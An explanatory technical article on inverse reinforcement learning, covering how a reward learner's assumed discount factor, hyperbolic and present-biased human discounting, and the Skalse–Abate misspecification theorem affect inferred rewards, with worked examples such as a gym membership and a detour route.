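# Wrong discount factors and time-inconsistent people in reward learning

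## What does a reward learner assume about how people value the future?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. A program searches for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain how someone drives, shops or picks films. But many choices involve waiting. Someone who takes a small pleasure today over a larger one next month may not care much for the larger one, or may care for it a great deal but give next month little weight. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so the program needs an assumption about how the person weighs later rewards against sooner ones to tell them apart. Economists and psychologists still disagree about what that assumption should be.

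### From rewards to behaviour and back

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choosing in steps. At every step the world is in some state s. The agent, meaning whoever is choosing, takes an action a, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s'. The reward function R(s, a, s') attaches a number to each such move. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The agent wants a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counted at less than full weight:

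G = R₀ + gamma × R₁ + gamma² × R₂ + ...

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and gamma, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person or agent under observation, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function gives rise to a policy, which the IRL algorithm then inverts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list three models as the most common.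 The simplest is optimality, where the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Under Boltzmann-rationality, the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(alpha × Q(s, a)), where Q is the Q-value under optimal play, so better actions are more likely but not certain. In the related maximal causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

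Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with an alpha of 1 chooses between two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0. The model gives the better action a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 73%. A reward learner inverts this model, so if the demonstrator picks one action 73% of the time, it infers that the action's Q-value is 1 higher than the other's. Alpha controls how noisy the choices are. When alpha is 0, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as alpha grows, the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the better action.

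To recover a reward from a Q-value, the algorithm also needs a discount factor, gamma. Suppose it has found that an action has a Q-value of 8.1, all of it due to a single reward two steps later. If gamma is 0.9, that reward must be 10, since 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If gamma is 0.99, it must be about 8.3. Both answers fit the behaviour perfectly, so in this case the algorithm has to assume a gamma rather than infer it from the behaviour.

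A behavioural model is misspecified if it differs from the process that produced the data. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable with human beings, whose behaviour is far more complicated than any of the three standard models. How much it matters depends on what the learner is for. Imitation learning aims to get a machine to do a task the way the demonstrator does it, so the inferred reward can be quite wrong about the demonstrator's goals as long as the behaviour is right. In preference elicitation, the goal is to learn what the demonstrator wants, so an error in the reward function is a failure even if the model predicts behaviour well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and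 still be wrong about what the person values.

### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight that a reward t steps away receives now, with d(0) = 1. Nearly all IRL work assumes exponential discounting, d(t) = gamma^t, which is only one possible form. Its weights add up to 1/(1 − gamma), which serves as a rough planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that rewards still matter. For gamma = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, and for gamma = 0.99 it is 100. The cut-off is gradual. At gamma = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and later steps carry the rest.

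Psychologists and behavioural economists often prefer hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. The weight on a reward falls steeply with delay at first and more slowly later. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler stand-in. It gives an immediate reward weight 1 and a reward at any later step t weight beta × delta^t, which is exponential discounting with one extra factor of beta, where beta is at most 1. Beta measures present bias, the extra pull of immediate rewards. There is no present bias when beta is 1, and the bias grows as beta falls.

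| Steps away | Exponential, gamma = 0.9 | Exponential, gamma = 0.99 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, beta = 0.75, delta = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

In the hyperbolic column, a reward loses half its weight after one step, and its weight at ten steps suggests extreme impatience. At a hundred steps, however, its weight is more than 300 times what it would be under exponential discounting at 0.9. No single gamma can match hyperbolic discounting at every distance. Hyperbolic weights also shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity, so a steady reward that never ends would have infinite value. Theorists who work with hyperbolic agents therefore usually restrict themselves to problems that are certain to end.

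### Plans that people abandon

The shape of the discount curve matters because some shapes make people change their minds. Evans and colleagues use a standard example with hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 per day. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the agent compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, it compares 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110. But on day 30, when the $100 is available immediately, the agent switches to it, even though the offers are the same and it has learned nothing new. This is a preference reversal, and an agent prone to such reversals is time-inconsistent.

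Exponential discounting never produces a preference reversal. With gamma = 0.9 per day, $110 is worth 99% as much as $100 a day earlier, whether the earlier date is today or a month away. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and can revise the plan later, and showed that only exponential discounting has this property. In discrete time, let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away. The trade-off between rewards t and t + 1 steps away depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). One step later, the same rewards are t − 1 and t steps away, so the trade-off depends on d(t)/d(t − 1). The person is sure to stick to the plan only if these ratios are equal for every pair of dates, which means each extra step must reduce the weight by the same factor. If that factor is gamma, the discount function is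 gamma^t, which Strotz named the harmony case.

The result applies only to discounting by distance from the present, and people can favour a date for other reasons. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, the weight he gives it does not change as the day approaches, so no conflict arises.

When preferences can reverse, "the best policy" has more than one meaning. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show this with the example of a gym membership. The agent first either buys a membership, for a reward of −1, or goes home, for 0. Once it has a membership, it can exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. If it exercises, it then receives a reward of 30 from the benefits. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

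At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, more than going home, so the agent would like to join the gym and use it. Once it has bought the membership, the unpleasant part is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

A naive agent wrongly expects its later selves to follow its present plan. It buys the membership because it intends to exercise, but then goes home instead and ends up with −1. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. It knows that it would not exercise and that a membership would only cost it 1, so it goes home straight away. A resolute agent sticks to the plan its first self preferred, so it buys the membership and exercises, even though by then it would rather not.

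In the equations that Evans and colleagues use, naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use when predicting their own later choices. The naive agent assumes its later self will still discount from today's vantage point, so a choice three steps ahead carries a delay of three. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, because its later self will discount from the time of the choice.

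Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all the same as ordinary optimal policies. With the gym rewards, an exponential agent buys a membership and exercises if its gamma is above about 0.59, and otherwise stays away. On this problem, then, the resolute agent behaves like a patient exponential agent and the sophisticated agent behaves like an impatient one. Only the naive agent, which buys a membership and then goes home, does something that an optimal exponential agent would not.

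Strotz had already described much of this in everyday terms. He used the word "spendthrifts" for people who don't notice their own inconsistency. People who do notice can either choose the best plan among those they will carry out, as the sophisticated agent does, or bind themselves in advance. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a fine of 2 for members who go home without exercising. With the fine, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth −2, so a sophisticated agent will exercise. At the start, the contract is worth +1 to this agent, so it should be glad to sign. A naive agent would see no point in the fine, since it already expects to exercise.

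Skalse and Abate leave open which of these agents people most resemble. A learner has to assume a type of agent as well as a discount function, since the same rewards and the same d(t) led to three different behaviors in the gym example.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even a learner with exactly the right behavioural model cannot recover the reward function completely, because some changes to the rewards leave behaviour as it was. The one that matters most for discounting is potential shaping. Give every state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and replace R with

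R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + gamma × Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Each move now adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. If the end point has a potential of zero, these amounts cancel along any path, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect.

Suppose the agent in the gym example discounts exponentially with gamma = 0.9. Give the state of holding an unused membership a potential of 10 and all other states a potential of 0. The reward for buying changes from −1 to −1 + 9 = 8, the reward for exercising from −16 to −26, and the reward for going home with the membership unused from 0 to −10. The new rewards seem to describe a very different person, who enjoys buying a membership and strongly dislikes whatever follows. Yet buying and exercising is worth 8.9 under both sets of rewards, and buying and going home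 is worth −1 under both, so no amount of watching this agent at the gym would show which set it has.

The cancellation works only at the gamma in the formula, so moving reward between steps can change behaviour at a different discount factor. At gamma = 0.5, the best plan under the original rewards is to go straight home, and buying and exercising is worth −1.5. Under the altered rewards, the best plan is to buy the membership and then go home, which is now worth 8 − 5 = 3.

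Skalse and Abate explain in the 2024 paper that if demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational and the learner models them correctly, unlimited data determine the reward function up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, and the other redistributes an action's reward among the possible next states without altering its expected amount. Neither affects how the reward function ranks policies in the demonstrators' environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there. But the same paper shows that even a slightly wrong model of the demonstrators can lead a learner to infer a badly wrong reward function.

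### How people discount in practice

Even if people discount exponentially, a learner can't look up an agreed value of gamma, because measured discount rates vary widely. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 experimental estimates from 56 studies and converted them to annual discount rates, where a rate r corresponds to an annual gamma of 1/(1 + r). The estimates run from −0.4, a preference for waiting, to 13.7, at which a reward a year away keeps less than 7% of its value. The mean is 0.80 and the median is 0.37.

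They also found a pattern consistent with selective reporting: negative and insignificant estimates seem to be missing from the literature, while implausibly large positive ones are published. Their preferred correction lowers the mean to 0.33, and other methods give means as low as 0.15. A rate of 0.80 corresponds to a planning horizon of a little over two years, 0.33 to four years, and 0.15 to nearly eight. Matousek and colleagues admit that the correction may be too strong, since experimenters who tune their questions to detect low rates could produce a similar statistical pattern without reporting selectively. Some of the spread is also real variation. For example, people were less patient about health than about money, so a person may not have a single discount rate.

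The clearest evidence on the shape of discounting comes from experiments with things that people consume on the spot. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) reviews many of them. In a 1998 study by Read and van Leeuwen, people choosing a snack to eat a week later picked an unhealthy one 51% of the time. When the week was up, they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, and they picked an unhealthy one 83% of the time. McClure and colleagues offered thirsty volunteers a choice between a squirt of juice and another one five minutes later. About 40% took the earlier squirt when it was available immediately, 30% when it was ten minutes away and 20% when it was twenty minutes away. The drop from 30% to 20% fits a hyperbola better than the quasi-hyperbolic form, which gives extra weight only to the immediate moment. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found similar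 reversals with work. When participants could revise their plans for a tedious task on the day, they tended to put the work off further.

Present bias is much weaker for money. In the same study, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated beta at 0.90 for effort and 0.97 for cash. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, found a beta of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.905 to 0.972 and 0.643 to 0.857, do not overlap. Present bias for effort fell between that for money and that for direct consumption. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from one experimental method. They also found that people are present-biased on average and that the type of reward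 was the main source of differences between studies, but the gap between money and other rewards shrank after they corrected for selective reporting.

One explanation for the gap is that experiments with money do not measure time preference, because people don't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues calculate that in the standard economic model, a 20-year-old who receives $100 should raise spending by about a penny a day. Someone who can borrow and save freely should compare the experimenter's offer with the market interest rate, so the choice reveals little about patience. Behaviour outside the laboratory gives this some support. In one experiment, more than half of those who took a smaller cheque immediately, rather than a larger one two weeks later, waited more than two weeks to cash it. But Andersen and colleagues found that their data from a Danish sample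 fit best on the assumption that people do spend such payments when they get them. More than 60% of the papers in the survey by Cohen and colleagues use money experiments, so a good part of the literature on discounting depends on a disputed assumption.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, raise a different doubt. They suspect that the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. The pattern was strongest among people whose choices were inconsistent or who were unsure of their own answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complicated. It also appeared almost unchanged in tasks that required similar calculations but had no delays in them. People with perfectly exponential preferences could therefore look hyperbolic because they make mistakes. (Other researchers accept the pattern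 but regard it as a sensible response to the risk that a delayed reward never comes.)

Such mistakes are a less natural explanation for the snacks and the postponed work, which involve little arithmetic. They also don't explain why some people pay to restrict themselves, as the sophisticated gym-goer would. Cohen and colleagues cite smokers who agreed to financial penalties if they smoked, and a savings experiment in the rural Philippines in which a quarter of participants put money into an account that was hard to withdraw from and paid no extra interest. But they also note that pure commitment products are rare in real markets, which is odd if many people are both present-biased and aware of it.

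These results are good evidence that people are present-biased about things they experience directly, but they leave the strength of that bias uncertain. Studies of households' saving and borrowing outside the laboratory add to the uncertainty. One that Cohen and colleagues review estimated a beta of 0.50. A reward learner mostly observes people eating, watching, working and putting things off, so the figure of 0.750 is probably a better guide for it than the one for money, but it is still an average over people and situations. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference and self-control almost always explain less than 5% of the differences between people in behaviour that involves such trade-offs, so it is risky to measure someone's discounting in one setting and use the result to model their behaviour in another.

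## How wrong does the inferred reward become when the assumed discount factor is slightly off?

Estimates of people's discount rates vary so much that a learner's assumed discount factor, gamma, will almost always be at least slightly wrong. In simple cases this does limited harm. If a demonstrator with a gamma of 0.9 attaches a reward of 2 to something one step away, a learner that assumes a gamma of 0.95 infers a reward of (0.9 × 2)/0.95 = 1.89, about 5% too low. The error grows with delay, reaching 42% at ten steps and 66% at twenty. But at any given delay, it shrinks to zero as the assumed gamma approaches the true one.

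In this example, the learner knew everything about the demonstrator's rewards except one number, but usually it has to infer many rewards at once. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity to misspecification, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner considering every possible reward function can end up with a badly wrong one, however small its error in gamma.

### When a behavioural model counts as robust

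Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns each reward function into a policy. The demonstrator has a true reward function R* and follows a model g, so the learner observes the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, the learner infers a reward function Rₕ that would produce the same policy under its own model f, so that f(Rₕ) = g(R*). For example, f and g might both be Boltzmann-rational, with a discount factor of 0.95 in f and 0.9 in g.

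They call f epsilon-robust to misspecification with g if every reward function that the learner could return lies within a distance epsilon of the truth. In symbols, whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ must be at most epsilon. The full definition adds three conditions:

- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ must also be at most epsilon. The learner would then do well if its model were right, which excludes cases where the demonstrator's quirks happen to avoid the model's blind spots.
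- Every policy that g can produce must be one that f can produce too, so the learner never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g must differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, the learner can tolerate a demonstrator with reward function R who departs from the model exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some other reward function within epsilon of R.

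### How far apart are two reward functions?

The definition needs a measure of distance between reward functions, and comparing their numerical values doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but changes no choices. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, yet the two rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

Skalse and Abate therefore use the STARC distance, which strips out the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. It takes three steps to calculate:

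1. Take all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or by redistributing an action's reward among its possible next states. Pick the smallest of them, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. Divide it by its size, so that the scale of the rewards no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

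The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In a single choice between soup, fish and pie, potential shaping can only add the same amount to every dish. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 are at a distance of 0.14. Rewards of 2, 0 and 1, which swap the fish and the pie, are at a distance of 0.5, even though soup is still the best dish. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which reverse the order, are at a distance of 1.

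A reward function that is indifferent between all policies shrinks to zero in the first step, which puts it exactly 0.5 away from every reward function that is not indifferent. So a learner could guarantee a distance of at most 0.5 without observing anyone, by always concluding that the person doesn't care what happens. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between reward functions that are nearly at right angles. By their formula, a right angle gives 0.71, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.)

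STARC distance also limits how much harm a wrong reward function can do. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another because the inferred reward function ranks the new one at least as high. The loss under the true reward function is then at most

U × (STARC distance) × (value of the best policy − value of the worst),

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. In the menu example, a learner that has swapped the fish and the pie might replace fish with pie. This costs the person 1, which is half the gap between soup and pie. There is a matching lower limit: for any two reward functions, some replacement of this kind costs at least a fixed multiple of their distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, relative to what is at stake. Any other measure with both properties agrees with it up to constant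 factors.

Potential shaping and the ranking of policies both depend on the discount factor, so calculating a STARC distance requires choosing one.

### The theorem

Let f be a behavioural model with discount factor gamma₁, and let g be the same model with a different discount factor, gamma₂. Suppose that potential shaping with a model's own discount factor never changes the behaviour that model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that f is then not epsilon-robust to misspecification with g for any epsilon below 0.5. This holds however close gamma₁ and gamma₂ are, and whichever discount factor the STARC distance uses. The environment only has to be non-trivial, meaning that in at least one state the agent's action affects what happens next.

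The condition on potential shaping holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy demonstrators, and Skalse and Abate expect it to hold for nearly any model with exponential discounting. Since a learner could guarantee 0.5 by ignoring the demonstrator, it has no worthwhile guarantee when gamma is wrong. By contrast, a wrong softmax parameter alpha is harmless in this framework because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive constant.

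The result is most striking for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, because they recover the ranking of policies perfectly when the discount factor is right. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour cannot always recover the ranking even with the right discount factor, because reward functions with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) had earlier asked only whether the inferred reward function was guaranteed to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and showed that with a wrong gamma it was not. They added that the policies would "presumably" be similar if the two discount factors were close, but left that case for later work. The 2024 theorem shows that this similarity is not guaranteed. Skalse and Abate (2024) repeat the theorem in a longer paper,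 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and respond to several objections.

### Why a small error can reverse a preference

Skalse and Abate explain the mechanism with a three-state environment. From s0, the agent can go to the end either directly or through s1. Suppose going directly gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. A demonstrator with a gamma of 0.9 values the detour at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it prefers the detour.

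Suppose we now add 0.9x to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract x from the reward for the second. This is potential shaping. At a gamma of 0.9, the x subtracted one step later is discounted to 0.9x, so the two changes cancel and the detour is still worth 1.8, whatever the value of x.

At a gamma of 0.95, the repayment weighs more heavily and the loan is a bad deal. The detour is now worth

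0.9x + 0.95 × (2 − x) = 1.9 − 0.05x.

With x = 20, the rewards on the detour are 18 and then −18, and the detour is worth 0.9. Going straight to the end is worth 1, so the preference has reversed.

Ann is the demonstrator with rewards of 0 and 2 on the detour, and Ben is the one with rewards of 18 and −18. Both have a gamma of 0.9, and if they are Boltzmann-rational with an alpha of 1, both take the detour 69% of the time. Because their behaviour is the same, a learner that assumes a gamma of 0.95 infers the same reward function for both, which might have rewards of 0 and 1.89 on the detour. At a gamma of 0.95, the detour is better than going straight to the end under this reward function and Ann's, but worse under Ben's. The inferred reward function is at a distance of 0 from Ann's and 1 from Ben's.

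With only two routes, two reward functions either agree or disagree completely, unless one of them is indifferent. Larger environments allow compromises, but if two possible true reward functions are at a distance of 1 from each other, the inferred one must be at least 0.5 from one of them, because its distances to the two add up to at least 1. This is where the 0.5 in the theorem comes from.

So far, the distance has used the learner's discount factor. If it uses the demonstrator's factor of 0.9 instead, Ann's and Ben's reward functions rank the two routes the same way, so it no longer matters that the learner can't tell them apart. But the learner, using a gamma of 0.95, also can't tell detour rewards of 0 and 1.89 from −19 and 21.89, because subtracting 19 from the first reward and adding 20 to the second leaves the detour's value at 0.95 unchanged. Both pairs fit the data equally well,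 so the behaviour gives the learner no reason to choose one over the other. At 0.9, however, the second pair makes the detour worth only 0.7, which reverses the preference that Ann and Ben share.

The proof has two cases because the learner's and the demonstrator's discount factors differ, so the discount factor used to measure distance between reward functions must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the demonstrator's, people with very different reward functions can behave identically. If it differs from the learner's, very different inferred reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

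In both cases, the theorem evaluates the true and inferred reward functions at a single discount factor. A learner does better if it also plans with its own gamma of 0.95, in the environment where it observed the demonstrator. Under Boltzmann-rationality, the demonstrator's most likely action in each state is also its best one. The learner has fitted its rewards to reproduce those action probabilities at 0.95, so it will choose the same best plan as the demonstrator. The errors from using the wrong discount factor in inference and in planning cancel, which may be enough for imitation. Planning with too short a horizon can even improve imitation. The errors don't cancel when the learner uses its rewards elsewhere. Suppose it has observed choices about a reward of 2 that was ten steps away, and has inferred a reward of 1.16. If it can later provide either that reward or one of 1.5, both immediately,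 it will pick the 1.5 even though the other is worth 2.

### How strange do the rewards have to be?

Ben is an odd person. The detour is worth only 0.8 more to him than the direct route, but it involves a gain of 18 and a loss of 18. The closer the learner's gamma is to 0.9, the larger the loan has to be to reverse the choice:

| Learner's gamma | Repayment x that makes the routes equal | Reward on the first step of the detour | Reward on the second step |
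|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.9 | 9.8 | −8.9 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 16.2 | −16 |
| 0.91 | 82 | 73.8 | −80 |
| 0.901 | 802 | 721.8 | −800 |

Limiting the size of the rewards to exclude possibly unrealistic ones, like those in the last row, does not restore the guarantee. If the detour is worth 1.01 to the demonstrator instead of 1.8, a loan with a repayment of 1.4 is enough to reverse the choice at a discount factor of 0.95. STARC distance counts this as a complete reversal because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is only 0.01 here.

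If every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, switching from one gamma to another changes the value of any policy by at most Rmax times the difference between the two planning horizons. This bound comes from adding up the changes in the discount weights over all steps. Switching between discount factors with nearly equal horizons can therefore reverse only choices between plans of nearly equal value. But a small change in gamma can sometimes change the horizon a lot. Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.901 lengthens the horizon from 10 to 10.1 steps, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 50 to 100.

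Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition describes a worst case, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail. Their main reply, in the longer paper, is that such pairs are not rare, because for every true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but ranks policies very differently at another discount factor. They conclude that assumptions about what people really want would not change the result.

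This reply is convincing when distance is measured at the demonstrator's gamma, because whatever the true reward function is, the learner may return one that reverses its ranking of the policies. The reply is weaker when distance is measured at the learner's gamma, because the data then determine how the inferred reward function ranks the policies. If everyone is like Ann, the learner's conclusion is right, even though Ben would have behaved the same way. Knowing more about what people want can help in this second case, although the learner may still get nearly tied choices wrong.

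The longer paper shows that a bias in the learner, such as one towards simple reward functions, can't reduce the error much by itself, though it might stop the learner from returning −19 and 21.89. If two reward functions that fit the behaviour are a distance of 1 apart, any reward function the learner returns will be at least 0.5 from one of them.

The theorem can fail if both the true and the inferred reward functions must come from a restricted set. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only a single transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so the argument about loans does not apply. But in the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate explain that the learner is safe in this example only because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. (Even that is true only if actions have certain outcomes. With chance involved, an impatient agent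 may take a fast and risky route to the reward where a patient one takes a slow and safe route.)

Milder restrictions may not be enough. Suppose rewards can depend only on which state the agent enters, with a reward of m for entering s1 and e for reaching the end. At a gamma of 0.9, the detour is worth m − 0.1e more than the direct route. This difference is 0.8 for a person with m = 1.8 and e = 10, and also for a person with m = −2.2 and e = −30. At 0.95, the first person still prefers the detour, but the second prefers to go straight to the end. The restriction excludes Ann and Ben but still allows two people the learner can't tell apart.

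A learner that relies on a restricted set of reward functions also has to be sure that the set contains the true one. Even if no two reward functions in the set differ by potential shaping, the learner may still rank policies incorrectly. For Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, their results imply that the ranking is guaranteed to stay exactly the same only if changing gamma has the same effect on behaviour as changing alpha for every reward function in the set.

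Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version. They start with a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with a probability of, say, 95%, and a learner that returns a member of this set whenever one fits the behaviour. If the learner's model is epsilon-robust on the set, the inferred reward function will be within epsilon of the truth with a probability of at least 95%. The set might contain all sufficiently simple reward functions, or all those that reward only a few things. But they don't work out whether any realistic set makes a learner robust to a wrong gamma, so the sketch gives no estimate of the typical error.

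### More optimistic results

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters and ask how far the inferred parameters are from the true ones. Under certain assumptions, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the demonstrator's actual choice probabilities and those that the learner's model predicts for the true rewards. (The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and c is a constant that depends on the assumptions.) For a wrong gamma, they show that this divergence is at most

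2 × (number of actions) × Rmax × (difference between the planning horizons).

The upper bound on the error therefore shrinks to zero as the assumed gamma approaches the true one, but it is very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 2, and gammas of 0.9 and 0.95, it allows a divergence of up to 80. For Ann, the actual divergence at s0, the only state where she has a choice, is about 0.001.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out the ambiguity that causes the problem. They assume that a single set of parameters fits the data best. They also assume strong log-concavity: as the parameters move in any direction from any point, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least some positive c. If the parameters allow loans like Ben's, changing the size of the loan doesn't affect the demonstrator's behaviour,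 so the curve is flat in that direction and no positive c exists.

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' result on three grounds: most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward function, log-concavity is an obscure condition that the paper mostly leaves unexamined, and the distance between parameters is a poor measure of whether two reward functions agree. Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They treat the ambiguity about which reward function fits best as a separate problem, give a simple navigation example that violates log-concavity, and warn that relying on their result where its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

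A simulation also tested wrong discount factors in three small grid worlds. An agent could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or travel past lava to a goal with a larger reward, which the learner had to infer. The agent's moves went astray 30% of the time. The demonstrator's gamma was lower than the learner assumed, which made the waypoint more attractive. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily as the demonstrator's choices moved away from the model's predictions, and small departures produced only small errors. But the learner had to infer only the reward at the goal, so it could not get the rest of the reward function wrong. The experiment shows that a learner with a good description of the task can cope with a slightly wrong gamma, but it doesn't test what happens when the learner has to infer the whole reward function.

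Larger errors in the model do more damage in practice. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. They compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Using the wrong model did far more harm than any differences between the biases. In one example, a demonstrator who can see only four steps ahead heads for a small reward because the larger one is out of sight. The learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality wrongly concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. This is better evidence about serious mistakes than about slight ones, because ignoring everything beyond a few steps is very different from having a discount factor 0.01 away from the assumed value.

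More recent papers mostly try to avoid the problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the results of Skalse and Abate and of Hong and colleagues as a reason to learn the behavioural model from data instead of assuming one. It says Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong model almost always leads to an incorrect reward function, which is too strong if "incorrect" means badly wrong. Their theorem shows that large errors can't be ruled out, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error from finite data, but only for demonstrators who fit the assumed model. For other demonstrators, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the demonstrator's own.

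Observing the same person in different environments is a more direct remedy. Suppose that in a second environment, the action that begins the detour keeps its reward but leads straight to the end. Ann would get 0 for that action and would prefer the direct route, which gives 1. Ben would get 18 for it and would take it. A learner that sees both environments can therefore tell Ann and Ben apart. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove this kind of ambiguity, and they develop a method for choosing which environments to observe. If the demonstrator doesn't quite fit the assumed model, their guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour under that model. Their tasks have a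 fixed length and no discounting, though, so they leave open how much a learner with a slightly wrong gamma would gain from the extra environments.

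## Why can a planning horizon shorter than the true one work better?

The errors from a wrong discount factor can cancel when a learner uses the same one to infer rewards and to plan. A wrong discount factor can even help. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found that a learner usually copied the demonstrator better when it assumed a lower discount factor than the demonstrator's true one, especially when it had seen few demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that an agent planning with an inaccurate model of its environment can do better by looking less far ahead.

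### How a long horizon leads to overfitting

Suppose a demonstrator on a large grid passes up a reward of 1 and walks north. A learner might explain this with a single larger reward somewhere to the north. If no reward can exceed 10, a learner with a gamma of 0.5 has to place that larger reward within three steps, since 10 × 0.5⁴ is less than 1. With a gamma of 0.9 it can be up to 21 steps away, and with 0.99 up to 229. All of these placements explain the observed move, but they predict different behaviour in places the demonstrator never visited. With only a few observations, a learner with a long horizon can easily overfit, choosing a wrong explanation that matches the choices it has seen and does badly on the rest.

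Xu and colleagues count the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function at a given gamma. They consider only reward functions that give the highest immediate reward in each state to one fixed action, because otherwise any policy could be optimal. At a gamma of 0, only the policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward is counted. Every policy counted at a lower gamma is also counted at a higher one. For gamma close to 1, they construct an environment with S states and A actions where the count is at least (A − 1)^(S − 1) × S. With 100 states and nine actions, that is about 10⁹¹ policies.

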